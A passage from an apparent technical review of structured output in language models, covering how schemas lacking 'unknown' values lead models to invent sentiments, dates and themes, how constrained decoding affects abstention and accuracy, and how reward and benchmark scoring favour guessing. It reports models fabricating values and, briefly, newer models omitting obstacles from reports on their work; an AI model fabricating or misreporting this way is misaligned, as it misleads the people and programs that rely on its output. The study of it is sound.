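| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a format causing fabrication. It invented something in one of its 40 prose answers, never when the schema had escape values, and every time when the schema lacked them. For example, it described opinion as "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

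In the last column, the required list of sentiments contains only concrete moods, so any output that satisfies the schema counts as a fabrication. A score of 100% therefore means the model never refused to fill in the schema, and Haiku's 0% means it always refused.

The middle column tests whether models say "unknown" when they should, because the schema there accepted an honest answer. GPT-5.5 always gave one, and Opus nearly always did. The nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fabricated answers in 60% to 100% of trials. These models are small, with at most 26 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest open-weight models.

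For most of the open models, though, the form is not the main cause of fabrication. They also fabricated in 65% to 100% of their prose answers, where they were free to say that evidence was missing. Sonnet fabricated in 98% of its prose answers. A field for reporting missing evidence adds little for a model that doesn't report it in free text.

Haiku's results show that escape values aren't always harmless. Without them, Haiku refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Adding them made the schema look possible to complete, so Haiku filled it in instead of refusing. Some of the resulting records were honest, but it fabricated in 58% of trials.

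Usman's scoring may be a little harsh on the sentiment field, since 12,400 likes are some evidence of approval. It isn't too harsh on the quotes and themes, which have no basis in the input. The invented due date is more like the quotes and themes than the sentiment field, because nothing in the supplier's letter suggests one.

### Where the fabrications appear

A second set of inputs consists of 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed. Each ticket gives details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its answers in prose or with escape values and in all of them without, and here Usman scored each field separately:

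| Required field | Fabrications by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment (enum) | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints (list) | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote (text) | 0 of 20 |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 invents customer quotes, but it invented none in this count. The model wrote "no quote available" in the text field. The enum did not allow such an answer, so the model inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". That is a reasonable guess, but the record presents it as if it were based on the call itself.

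A `due_date` field that accepts only dates has no room for a disclaimer, and neither does the enum. A text field is safer when a person reads the output, but a program that expects a quote will treat "no quote available" as the customer's words unless the developer has handled that case.

Usman recommends an automatic check that flags every required enum without an escape value. This check would flag the schema that made GPT-5.5 fabricate, but it would pass the schema with escape values, and six of the open models fabricated every time they used that schema.

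GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly when the tickets included transcripts, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain their refusals on the untranscribed calls.

A model's behaviour on one kind of document is a poor predictor of its behaviour on another. Sonnet invented public reactions in 90% of trials with either schema, but it never fabricated in the ticket test, whatever the format. Usman suggests that safety training may lead models to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than describing a crowd. The ticket schema also had a field for a verbatim quote, which makes fabrication more obvious. Neither explanation has been tested, and the study has a single author and covers only two kinds of input, both synthetic and in English.

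### When the escape value is in the grammar

In these tests, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Usman therefore repeated the social media test on five open models with constrained decoding. In one version, the grammar permitted `insufficient_evidence` in both enums and null in the text and list fields. All five models fabricated in every trial.

Whether an answer counted as a fabrication depended on three fields: the sentiment, the themes and the representative reaction. By Usman's count, the models used an escape value in these fields in none of 203 trials, although the results table lists only 200. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, however. In a typical case, the model reported a positive sentiment, listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote, and gave the controversy as `insufficient_evidence`.

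The data don't fully support Usman's interpretation that the models noticed the escape value and avoided it where using it would have meant giving up an answer. Two of the five models produced all 12 escapes, and the other three never used the value, so their results don't show whether they noticed it. The pattern also doesn't show a motive, since it may simply be easier to infer a sentiment than a level of controversy from numbers of likes.

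It does show that permitting an escape value is not enough to make models use it. The models here gave the permitted value too little probability to select it. With the letter-tone enum, by contrast, blocking invalid tokens removed the honest answer because the enum lacked "unknown".

Instructing models not to fabricate was no more reliable. Usman told them not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With the required schema, it made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely for one open model, phi-4, which returned nulls in fields that did not allow them. Opus resisted fabrication with or without the instruction. Each model had only ten trials. Usman reports no result for the instruction combined with escape values, an obvious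 combination for developers to try.

### Refusals that break the parser

When a schema doesn't allow an honest answer, a model can avoid lying only by breaking the schema. In the social media test, Haiku did this in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON treats a prose reply as an error. If it retries until the output parses, it may discard the refusals and eventually accept a fabricated record.

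On the untranscribed tickets, Opus sometimes refused by returning valid JSON with its own fields, a `status` of `insufficient_data` and a `reason`. Usman calls this a *structured refusal* and suggests that AI companies train models to produce it. The output still fails schema validation, but a program that checks for the status can distinguish a refusal from a garbled reply and pass the reason to staff.

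Strict enforcement would prevent that response too, since the grammar would block the unexpected field names.

Only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced neither fabrications nor broken output in the table. But zero fabrications in 40 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, which could be too high for payments. If one letter in twenty lacked a due date and the model invented dates for 9% of those, 0.45% of all records would contain a false date. That is nearly all of the 0.5% error rate the company can tolerate, before counting misread amounts or account numbers.

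### Declining to call a tool

An agent also has to recognise when none of its tools fits a request. If a supplier's letter only announces a new office address, a payment agent should not schedule a transfer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this decision on three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

The test uses 200 requests, each in two versions. In one version, the right tool is among ten candidates. In the other, it is missing, and the correct answer is "None". Lee ran each version in English and Korean under three conditions with exactly the same prompt:

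- The model writes freely, for up to 256 tokens.
- The software stops the model at the end of the first line.
- The software also restricts the answer to the ten tool names and "None".

The middle condition matters because a grammar determines both which tokens the model may write and where the answer ends. Someone comparing only the first and last conditions would attribute both effects to the restriction on tokens.

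The table shows how often each model correctly declined, in percent:

| Model and language | Free | Stopped after one line | Stopped and restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

Compared with free writing, the full constraint reduced correct abstentions by up to 29.5 points. The loss was statistically clear in four of the six rows, and no row showed a clear gain. In the second row, stopping early reduced correct abstentions by 20 points and restricting the tokens raised them by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after test would have shown almost no change.

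Lee found that, across all six rows, the restriction turned 698 wrong answers into correct abstentions. Of these, 545 had contained no readable answer, so the corrections came mostly from turning unusable text into a usable answer. None had been a correct decision that the scoring rule had rejected. However, the restriction turned correct abstentions into tool calls more often than it corrected wrong answers, for a net loss of about 8 points on average compared with answers that merely stopped early.

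The permitted list always included "None" so that models could decline. The prompt also told the model to answer "None" if no tool applied and gave two examples of doing so. The losses therefore show that a model can decline less often under a constraint even when the constraint allows it to decline.

This can happen when a model writing freely would begin with a sentence such as "There is no suitable tool". The grammar blocks "There", so the model has to choose between "None" and the first tokens of ten tool names. Lee measured how much probability the grammar removed at the first token. For the two larger models, the more probability it removed, the more likely correct abstentions were to turn into tool calls. The smallest model showed no clear relation.

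The constraint did help when a suitable tool existed. For the 1.7B model in English, it raised correct tool choices by 11.2 points but cut correct abstentions by 26.5. If both kinds of error matter equally, the constraint improves results overall only when more than 70% of requests need a tool. For an agent that can move money, that share would have to be higher, since a wrong transfer usually does more harm than a missed one.

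These figures come from very small models on one software stack, and Lee used plain text completion instead of the chat format that Qwen's developers document for these models. In the chat format, all three models produced far fewer unreadable answers, and the two larger ones declined more accurately. The models also had no separate reasoning step. A service that lets a model reason freely before applying the grammar might lose less.

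### Why models avoid the escape value

Usman argues that companies train models to treat following a format as a strict rule and abstaining as a mild preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100% fits this explanation well, as do the differences among the Claude models. The smallest Claude model refused to fill in the required schema, while the mid-sized one filled it in. Size alone can't explain that order, so training is a likely cause, though Usman had no access to information about how Anthropic trained the models. The explanation works less well for models that also fabricate in prose, where no required format conflicts with abstaining.

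Scoring may be part of the reason models guess when the schema allows "unknown". *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) argues that training rewards fluent completion over caution. Benchmarks that contain only answerable fields create the same incentive, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "unknown" never can.

Including blank fields in a benchmark reduces the incentive to guess but does not remove it. *ExtractBench* (July 2026), a benchmark for business documents, gives credit for a null when the document leaves a field blank. A wrong value counts as a miss, as does a null when the document has a value. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a smudged letter has no due date and a 40% chance that its due date is 17 December. On average, a null scores 0.3 points and a guess of 17 December scores 0.4, even though the guess is wrong 60% of the time. If the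 benchmark deducted a point for a wrong date, the guess would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and the null would be the better answer.

An unrelated benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (February 2026), counts invented values and missed values as separate kinds of error, so developers can give invented values more weight.

Some training material goes further and tells models to fill the gap. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, present an Apple benchmark in which models extract data from images. Its prompt says never to hallucinate values, but also requires a placeholder for any required field that the image doesn't answer:

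| Type of field | Prescribed placeholder |
|---|---|
| Text | `#` |
| Number | 0 |
| True or false | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |
| Enum | The first value in the list |

A schema's own default takes precedence, and a text field may be null only if the schema says so. The rules make scoring predictable, and a person who knows them would recognise the 1970 date as a placeholder, but a payment program might treat the invoice as decades overdue and pay it at once. The enum rule is worse because its result looks like any other answer. For the letter-tone enum of "mixed", "negative" and "positive", it prescribes the first value, "mixed", for every letter without a tone. Adding "unknown" would help only if the developer put it first.

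Feng and colleagues used the same rules to generate training data, and they also trained a model with a reward for matching the reference answers. The reward is the square of the share of matching fields, multiplied by 0.8 if the output breaks the schema. For the undated letter, whose reference answer would contain the 1970 date, three responses with correct values in the other three fields would earn:

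| Due date in the response | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1970-01-01 | 1² | 1.00 |
| 2026-12-31, invented | 0.75² | 0.56 |
| "not stated", which breaks the schema | 0.8 × 0.75² | 0.45 |

An honest "unknown" receives the lowest reward because the reward function counts it as both a wrong value and a formatting error. Training with this reward raised the share of schema-compliant outputs from 58.7% to 72.0%, but the share of matching fields only from 45.6% to 47.1%.

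This was one small research model, so it isn't evidence of how companies train their commercial models. Still, it shows how a developer can unintentionally teach a model to avoid "unknown". A direct test would require training two models the same way, except that only one is rewarded for correct escape values.

### Ways to raise abstention

More capable models will not necessarily solve the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent Codex substantially reduced the omissions. These tests concern reports on an agent's work, not fields in a schema, but failing to mention a missing file is much like failing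 to mark a missing date as unknown.

Hintsanen tried combining an instruction to abstain with a check outside the model. The check computes a *support deficit*:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

Here A is the agreement among three answers to the same question, P is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the source text. If S exceeds 0.55, the program withholds the answer.

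The test had 50 questions, only ten of which had a clear answer in the text provided. Without either measure, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 30% to 50% of all the questions when they should have abstained or answered differently. The check alone lowered that to 18–24%, the instruction alone to 0–6%, and both together to 0–4%. However, the two GPT-4o models then wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions.

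With the GPT-4o models, the check missed 70% of the cases where two sources contradicted each other. A model that keeps choosing the same source gives stable answers whose words all occur in the text. The lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases are 0.67 for A, 0.46 for P and 0.26 for C, which give an S of about 0.54, so the answer just passes. A letter with two due dates could pass the check in the same way, so the payment program would still need the model to return `Conflicting`.

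The instruction worked better here than in Usman's test with the required schema. The models could reply with only "ABSTAIN", whereas Usman's schema had no place for it. But Hintsanen's models are old, the test is small and the answers were not JSON records, so it is unclear whether combining an instruction with an escape value would work as well.

### One field, the whole record or a refusal

A developer can put "unknown" in different places. For the undated letter, the main designs look like this:

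| Design | What the model returns | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape value per field | `NotStated` for the date, and the other three values | Keeps the amount, currency and account | The model has to use it for every missing field |
| Record-level status | `Incomplete`, with a list of missing fields | One decision covers the record | Can discard values that the letter does state |
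| Structured refusal | A `status` and a `reason` instead of the record | Works even if the developer forgot an "unknown" case | Fails validation, and enforcement blocks it |

Usman tested only the first design systematically, and Opus produced the third on its own. If a developer adds such a refusal to the schema as an alternative, it becomes a record-level status and enforcement no longer blocks it.

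Per-field escape values suit a letter that lacks one item, such as the date, because the company can ask the supplier for it and keep the rest. They are less suitable for a document that isn't an invoice, because the model has to choose the escape value in all four fields, while a record-level `NotAnInvoice` requires only one correct choice. If a model used each escape value 95% of the time, independently, it would get all four fields right in only 81% of such documents.

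The status should come before the other fields, since a model writes in order. If the status comes last, the model has already filled in a date and may then label the record complete. Each status value should also have its own set of fields, to avoid the contradictory records that the `enough_information` Boolean allowed.

The company can test which design works with its own model by running each one on copies of old letters with the due dates deleted. It should also run the unaltered letters to catch a model that answers `NotStated` too often. It would need to repeat the test after changing models, even within one product line, because on Usman's escape-value schema Opus fabricated in 9% of trials, Haiku in 58% and Sonnet in 90%.

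## Whether enforcing a format makes answers worse

If a schema leaves out "unknown", a developer can add it. But enforcing a format might worsen even the answers that the schema allows. For example, a model that would work out a due date correctly in prose might get it wrong in JSON.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) started much of this argument with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, school maths problems and puzzles such as Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names. The models answered in prose, in JSON requested by the prompt, or in the provider's "JSON mode". Tighter restrictions generally meant lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, but on classification tasks JSON mode did about as well as prose and sometimes better.

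Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model answered before doing any reasoning. The later gpt-4o-mini, with an enforced schema, scored 91.7% on the maths problems, compared with 94.6% in prose, but did slightly better with the schema on Last Letter.

Kurt's reply, *Say What You Mean*, came from dottxt, which sells structured generation. It pointed out that one JSON-mode prompt told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. With prompts that described the structure, Llama 3 8B scored one to four points higher with enforcement than without it on all three reasoning tasks. The largest gap, on Last Letter, was six questions out of 150, so the results are better evidence that enforcement did no harm than that it helped.

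Kurt also scored one set of recorded prose answers in three ways. The share marked correct was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. Much of the later disagreement also depends on how answers are scored.

### The request and the decoder

Asking a model for JSON and enforcing it are separate steps, and either could make the answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately on maths, science and logic questions. Models answered freely, with a prompt requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and with the same request plus enforcement. If a reply broke the format, the researchers still looked for the answer in it.

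Across six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 comparisons with a statistically clear loss, the loss was already present before enforcement. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and right answers most often turned wrong where the length changed most.

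Most of the commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested did not have this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average with enforced JSON than in free text, although the older GPT-5 nano lost accuracy. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on maths, because it filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of solving it. The researchers suspect that its training covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. All four are small or fast models, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

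Reddy and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier. They tested six older open models on the same 500 competition maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The fourth column comes from their main results, where an answer counts as correct only if the JSON is also valid.

| Model size | Question alone | Schema in prompt | Schema in prompt, valid JSON only | Schema enforced |
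|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 |

Describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points. Reddy and colleagues attribute the further drop to renormalisation, which scales up the probabilities of the tokens the format allows, when the total probability of those tokens is low. The engine forces the model to open with a brace and a field name to which it gave low probability, and the model then continues from that opening.

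The fourth column complicates that explanation. When invalid JSON counts as a failure, enforcement barely lowers scores, and five of the six models do as well or better with it. Many of the correct answers in the third column must therefore have been in replies that a JSON parser would reject. Enforcing this schema loses many correct answers for a program that can extract them from prose, but not for one that reads only JSON, which could not have used those answers anyway.

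This doesn't explain why Lee and colleagues, who also counted answers in broken replies, found such a small effect. Their average of 1.6 points covers four formats and three subjects. For JSON on the maths problems, the combination that Reddy and colleagues used, enforcement lowered three of the six models' scores by 5.9 to 10.9 points. Newer models and a different schema may explain the rest of the difference. Reddy's schema made the model split its reasoning into a list of steps, while Lee's let it reason in one block of text.

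### The same prompt and the same format

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that most earlier comparisons changed more than the decoder. Their own experiment kept the prompt and the accepted format fixed and only switched enforcement on or off, for ten open models of 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. Enforcing the format and the permitted range of answers did as well as or better than free decoding.

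Their scoring is as strict as in the fourth column above. A reply fails if its JSON sits inside a Markdown code fence, which many programs strip. Under this rule, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school maths in JSON without enforcement and 86.7% with it. Enforcement therefore helps a program with a strict parser, but the higher score doesn't mean that the model became better at maths.

Enforcing a format alone often changed nothing for models that already followed it. The larger gains came from rules about the answer itself. On the Last Letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% with or without an enforced format, and 71.0% when the schema also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model found the letters a, a, d and y but wrote "aaday", and with the four-letter rule it wrote "aady".

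A rule that fixes the length of account numbers could correct a slip in the same way. But if a bad scan hides one digit, the rule prevents the model from writing an incomplete number, so it may invent the missing digit.

Tighter rules do not always help either. When Reddy and colleagues required school maths answers to be integers instead of strings, a 3B model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 63.0%. Their main results give 73.2% for what appears to be the same starting point, which would make the drop about ten points. It is unclear why their result differs from Nguyen's.

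### Why a permitted answer cannot lose probability

Nguyen and colleagues also prove a result about enforcement. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and Y\* the correct answer, made up of tokens s₁ to s_T. Without enforcement, the probability of Y\* is the product of its token probabilities, each depending on everything before it:

P(Y\* | x, R) = p(s₁) · p(s₂) · … · p(s_T)

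At each step t, enforcement divides the probability of a permitted token by the feasible mass Z_t. If the schema permits Y\*, then

P_C(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Every Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1, so their product is too, and dividing by it cannot lower the probability. The probability rises if the engine blocks anything the model might have written along the way.

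The result holds only if the prompt and the reasoning are the same in both cases, the schema permits the correct answer, and only that exact text counts as correct. Suppose a letter gives 17 December as the due date. Writing freely, the model produces one of three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Free | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| `2026-12-17` | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Another date in the right form | 0.20 | 0.25 |
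| "December 17, 2026" | 0.20 | 0 |

The engine blocks "December" at the first token, so Z₁ is 0.80 and every later Z_t is 1. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% under strict scoring, but falls from 80% to 75% under lenient scoring, which also accepts the date in words. Both results are correct for the same model, so the choice of baseline alone can reverse a finding.

The condition on reasoning matters just as much, because enforcement can change the reasoning itself if the model has to reason inside a JSON field, and the inequality then no longer applies. On Last Letter, with enforcement in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 65.2% when it reasoned in prose and then wrote a JSON answer. The 27-billion-parameter model's scores differed much less, at 93.3% and 95.7%.

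### When the correct answer is "unknown"

The result reverses if the schema excludes the correct answer. Enforcement then gives that answer zero probability, however probable it was without enforcement, as happened to "unknown" in the letter-tone example. If a letter is undated and the field accepts only dates, enforcement guarantees a wrong record.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a milder kind of exclusion. Their prompt asked whether film reviews were "Positive" or "Negative", but the decoder allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points across four small models. The drop was modest because the substitutes mean nearly the same as the original labels, whereas a format that accepts only dates has no close substitute for "not stated".

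Their main benchmarks contain only questions that have answers, so the favourable results there do not show what happens when a value is missing. Adding `NotStated` to the schema means the inequality covers that answer again, but only in that exact form. If a model would have expressed its doubt in a sentence, the schema can still exclude that doubt, which is why small models declined less often even when "None" was a permitted answer.

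### Rejected records become wrong ones

Reddy and colleagues use the same equation to argue that enforcement is harmful. It applies to every valid answer, wrong ones included, and a wrong answer can gain far more than the right one. In the earlier payment-terms example, suppose "due on receipt" is correct:

| Outcome | Free, with a validator | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terms | 45% | 50% |
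| Wrong terms, valid record | 5% | 50% |
| Rejected | 50% | 0 |

Accuracy has gone up, as it must under the inequality, but the share of wrong records that reach the payment code has gone up tenfold. That is a bad trade for a company that can retry or send a rejected letter to a person.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found the same pattern in real models. Three small ones, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, answered arithmetic, logic and similar questions:

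| | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the format barely changed the number of usable correct answers. Nearly all the records that a validator used to reject became valid records with wrong contents, so a dashboard that tracked only validity would show a complete success. The effect depends on the model. Accuracy rose with enforcement for SmolLM2, one of the three models, but fell from 39.0% to 23.7% for a 3B model in a separate test.

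Ray's calendar test is closer to the payment agent. A 1.5B model filled in tool calls for meetings, with 200 requests in each condition. It got 91.5% of the calls right when the prompt only asked for JSON, but 48.0% with an enforced schema. Nearly all the errors with the schema were in the duration. For a 30-minute meeting, the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

Blocking invalid tokens can't explain this drop by itself. All the calls were valid even without enforcement, so an engine that blocked only invalid tokens would have left them almost unchanged. The engine may also have imposed, for instance, a field order or spacing that the schema doesn't require. Ray doesn't isolate the cause but does show that SmolLM2's accuracy changed from one decoding engine to another, so the results of testing a schema also depend on the software that enforces it.

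### A field's name is part of the prompt

Two schemas with the same structure can produce different answers if their field names differ. The model writes a field's name just before its value, so the name becomes part of the text that the value continues. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested how much this matters by changing one name from `steps` to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", while keeping the prompt, field order and field types fixed.

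On school maths problems, using the long name only in the schema improved the scores of five of the seven models and lowered those of the other two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. Llama-3.2-3B scored 68.5% when the prompt used the long name as well, so the mismatch between prompt and schema may have contributed to the drop. On harder maths, most effects were too small to distinguish from chance, although one model dropped by 17.8 points.

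Developers can't predict from these results which field name will suit a given model, so they should run the tests again after renaming a field, even if the change doesn't affect any downstream program. The name `due_date` presupposes that there is a due date, and a developer could easily try `due_date_if_stated` instead. Le tested only names that prompt the model to reason, so it is not yet known whether a name like this reduces invented dates.

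### Reason first, fill in the record second

The experiments agree best on a remedy, which is to let the model reason before the schema applies. It can do this in three ways:

- In a hidden scratchpad, which many current models have. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this clearly improved 43 of 72 comparisons and worsened 11.
- In a separate call. The model answers in prose, and a second call turns the answer into a record. This improved 42 comparisons and worsened 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens.
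- In one reply that changes mode. The model writes prose until it produces a trigger token, and enforcement starts there, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proposed in *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026).

Reddy and colleagues tested a version of the second method. The model first writes a draft without format constraints. The decoder then enforces the schema with the draft in the model's context, which makes the opening brace and field names more probable. On the competition maths problems, this raised the 14B model's score from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well below the drafts' score of 76.0%.

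The second step can also turn a correct draft into an incorrect record. In four models of up to 7 billion parameters, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct record. When the draft was wrong, the record was right at most 3.3% of the time. A program that uses two calls should therefore keep the draft and check that each value in the record also appears in it.

How much a payment agent gains depends on the letter it reads. Lee and colleagues expect enforcing a format to cause smaller losses on simple extraction, and copying a printed date takes little reasoning. But if the letter says "payable thirty days after delivery", the model has to find the delivery date and count forward before it writes the first digit of the year.

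The draft for the undated letter might contain the correct statement that no due date is given. If the record has no `NotStated` case, the company still pays on an invented date, even though that statement, which should have stopped the payment, is in its log.

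## How often a well-formed output is wrong, and which checks catch it

Once an engine enforces the schema, the remaining errors are in the values. Measured error rates range from about 3% to more than 75% of fields. Some of that variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from differences in the documents and scoring rules.

### Form and content scored separately

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then compared each value in the reply with an answer key. The test has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 on scanned or digital documents and 115 on meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as transcripts. Every model's output parsed and matched the schema more than 84% of the time, but no model got more than 80.4% of the values right.

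An invalid record scores zero for all its values, so value accuracy also counts failures of form. Dividing value accuracy by the share of valid records gives the accuracy within valid records. GPT-5.4 got 79.8% of values right and produced valid records 99.3% of the time, so about 80% of the values in its valid records were right. GPT-OSS-20B, which came last, got 66.7% of values right and produced valid records 84.5% of the time, which gives 79%. Almost the whole gap between these two models therefore came from invalid records. Enforcing the format might have closed most of it, unless GPT-OSS-20B's valid records were the easier ones, but about a fifth of the values would still have been wrong.

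Singh and colleagues tested enforcement with three models, using only the 115 meetings. Value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Oddly, GPT-5.4 matched the schema less often with enforcement (80.8% of records) than without it (86.9%). Replies had a limit of 2,048 tokens, so some may have been cut off.

Scoring requires an exact match, so some harmless differences count as errors. A model that wrote "First of December" where the answer key had "December 1st" got no credit, just like one that changed a product's target age from "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35". This matters most for meetings, where many answers are free text and the best model scored 23.7%.

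Newer models have barely improved the results. By July 2026, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard* listed 29 models, including Interfaze's own. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 82.0% of values right and 54.2% of records entirely right. GPT-5.5 got 79.5% of values right, against 78.3% for the much older GPT-4.1. Strict matching may lower all the scores, and most models ran with reasoning switched off.

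Short fields with one correct form are easier to extract. GPT-OSS-20B, last in this benchmark, extracted dates from ultrasound reports with 97.3% accuracy and numbers with 92.7% in *Who Fails Where?* (2026). *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) measured 94% accuracy on invoices with LlamaExtract, a commercial tool, and 91% on individual invoice lines. These figures are a better guide to the payment record than the meeting scores, but they are still far below the company's requirement that 99.5% of payments be wholly correct.

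### What enforcement repairs

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Each model did every task once without schema enforcement and once with each of two enforcement engines, making 210 runs. Without enforcement, 11 to 14 of each model's 14 outputs matched their schemas, while with either engine all 14 did.

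Enforcement also corrected some values that models had read correctly but written in the wrong notation. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98". Once the engine allowed only numbers, they wrote the right ones.

Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without enforcement, and the schema accepted a list with a single call. Llama-3.2-1B, with the XGrammar engine, requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the email had a body. A stricter schema could require two calls and a longer email, but a model could still satisfy it by adding more numbers.

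Larger models also narrowed the gap only slightly. With XGrammar enforcing the form, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 98.6% on content and the 3-billion-parameter one scored 99.1%. Without enforcement, both scored about 77%, because outputs in the wrong form often lost marks for content too.

Schema enforcement can help only if the provider accepts the schema. *ExtractBench*, Contextual AI's February 2026 benchmark, pairs 35 PDFs with 12,867 correct values. Without enforcement, six models produced valid JSON in 107 of 210 attempts, and in none of the 42 attempts at a 369-field schema for financial filings. Within the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields were right. With the providers' enforcement on, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, mainly because every provider rejected the résumé schema, which had previously produced 26 valid outputs.

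Validity also depends on the software between the model and the schema. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compared six Python implementations using the same model. Three came close to full validity and three fell well short, so a buyer learns little from a product description that promises "structured output". The paper also warns finance teams that output that can be parsed is not necessarily fit to post to the accounts.

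*ExtractBench* counts omitted and invented values separately. This matters for payments because an omitted due date delays a payment, while an invented one can trigger it. But the main results combine both with other errors in one pass rate, so they don't show how often the models invented values.

More recent systems do better on documents of moderate length. LlamaIndex tested 14 systems on 370 documents in the unrelated July 2026 *ExtractBench*, and its own product came first with 95.6%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. Scores were lower on long documents mainly because systems left out whole records.

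### Values that change while a model copies them

A model can corrupt correct data from a tool when it writes that data out. Hoang measured this in an AI travel agent that searches for flights, in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. The study ran 50 queries in each of four conditions. When the model rewrote the search results as a Markdown table, as JSON or under an enforced schema, it corrupted 11% to 13% of the cells, with little difference among the three formats. In the fourth condition, the program displayed the results to the user without passing them through the model, and no cell changed.

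In a follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, Hoang (2026) tested longer conversations, in which users narrow down a list of flights. The study compared two designs over 339 scored replies each, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One design put all the flights into the model's context and had the model write out each new table. The other kept the flights in the program's memory, and the model only translated requests such as "only afternoon departures" into settings for an ordinary filter. Replies were completely correct 45.7% of the time in the first design and 92.3% in the second. Hoang works for the company that operates the second design.

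Accuracy depended mostly on table size. When the model had to work through a table of five flights, 83% of its replies were correct, but with 100 flights only 6% were. In 96 of the 99 failures Hoang examined, the reply listed real flights but the wrong set of them. In one case the model showed 55 of 74 flights, then filtered only those 55 in its next reply.

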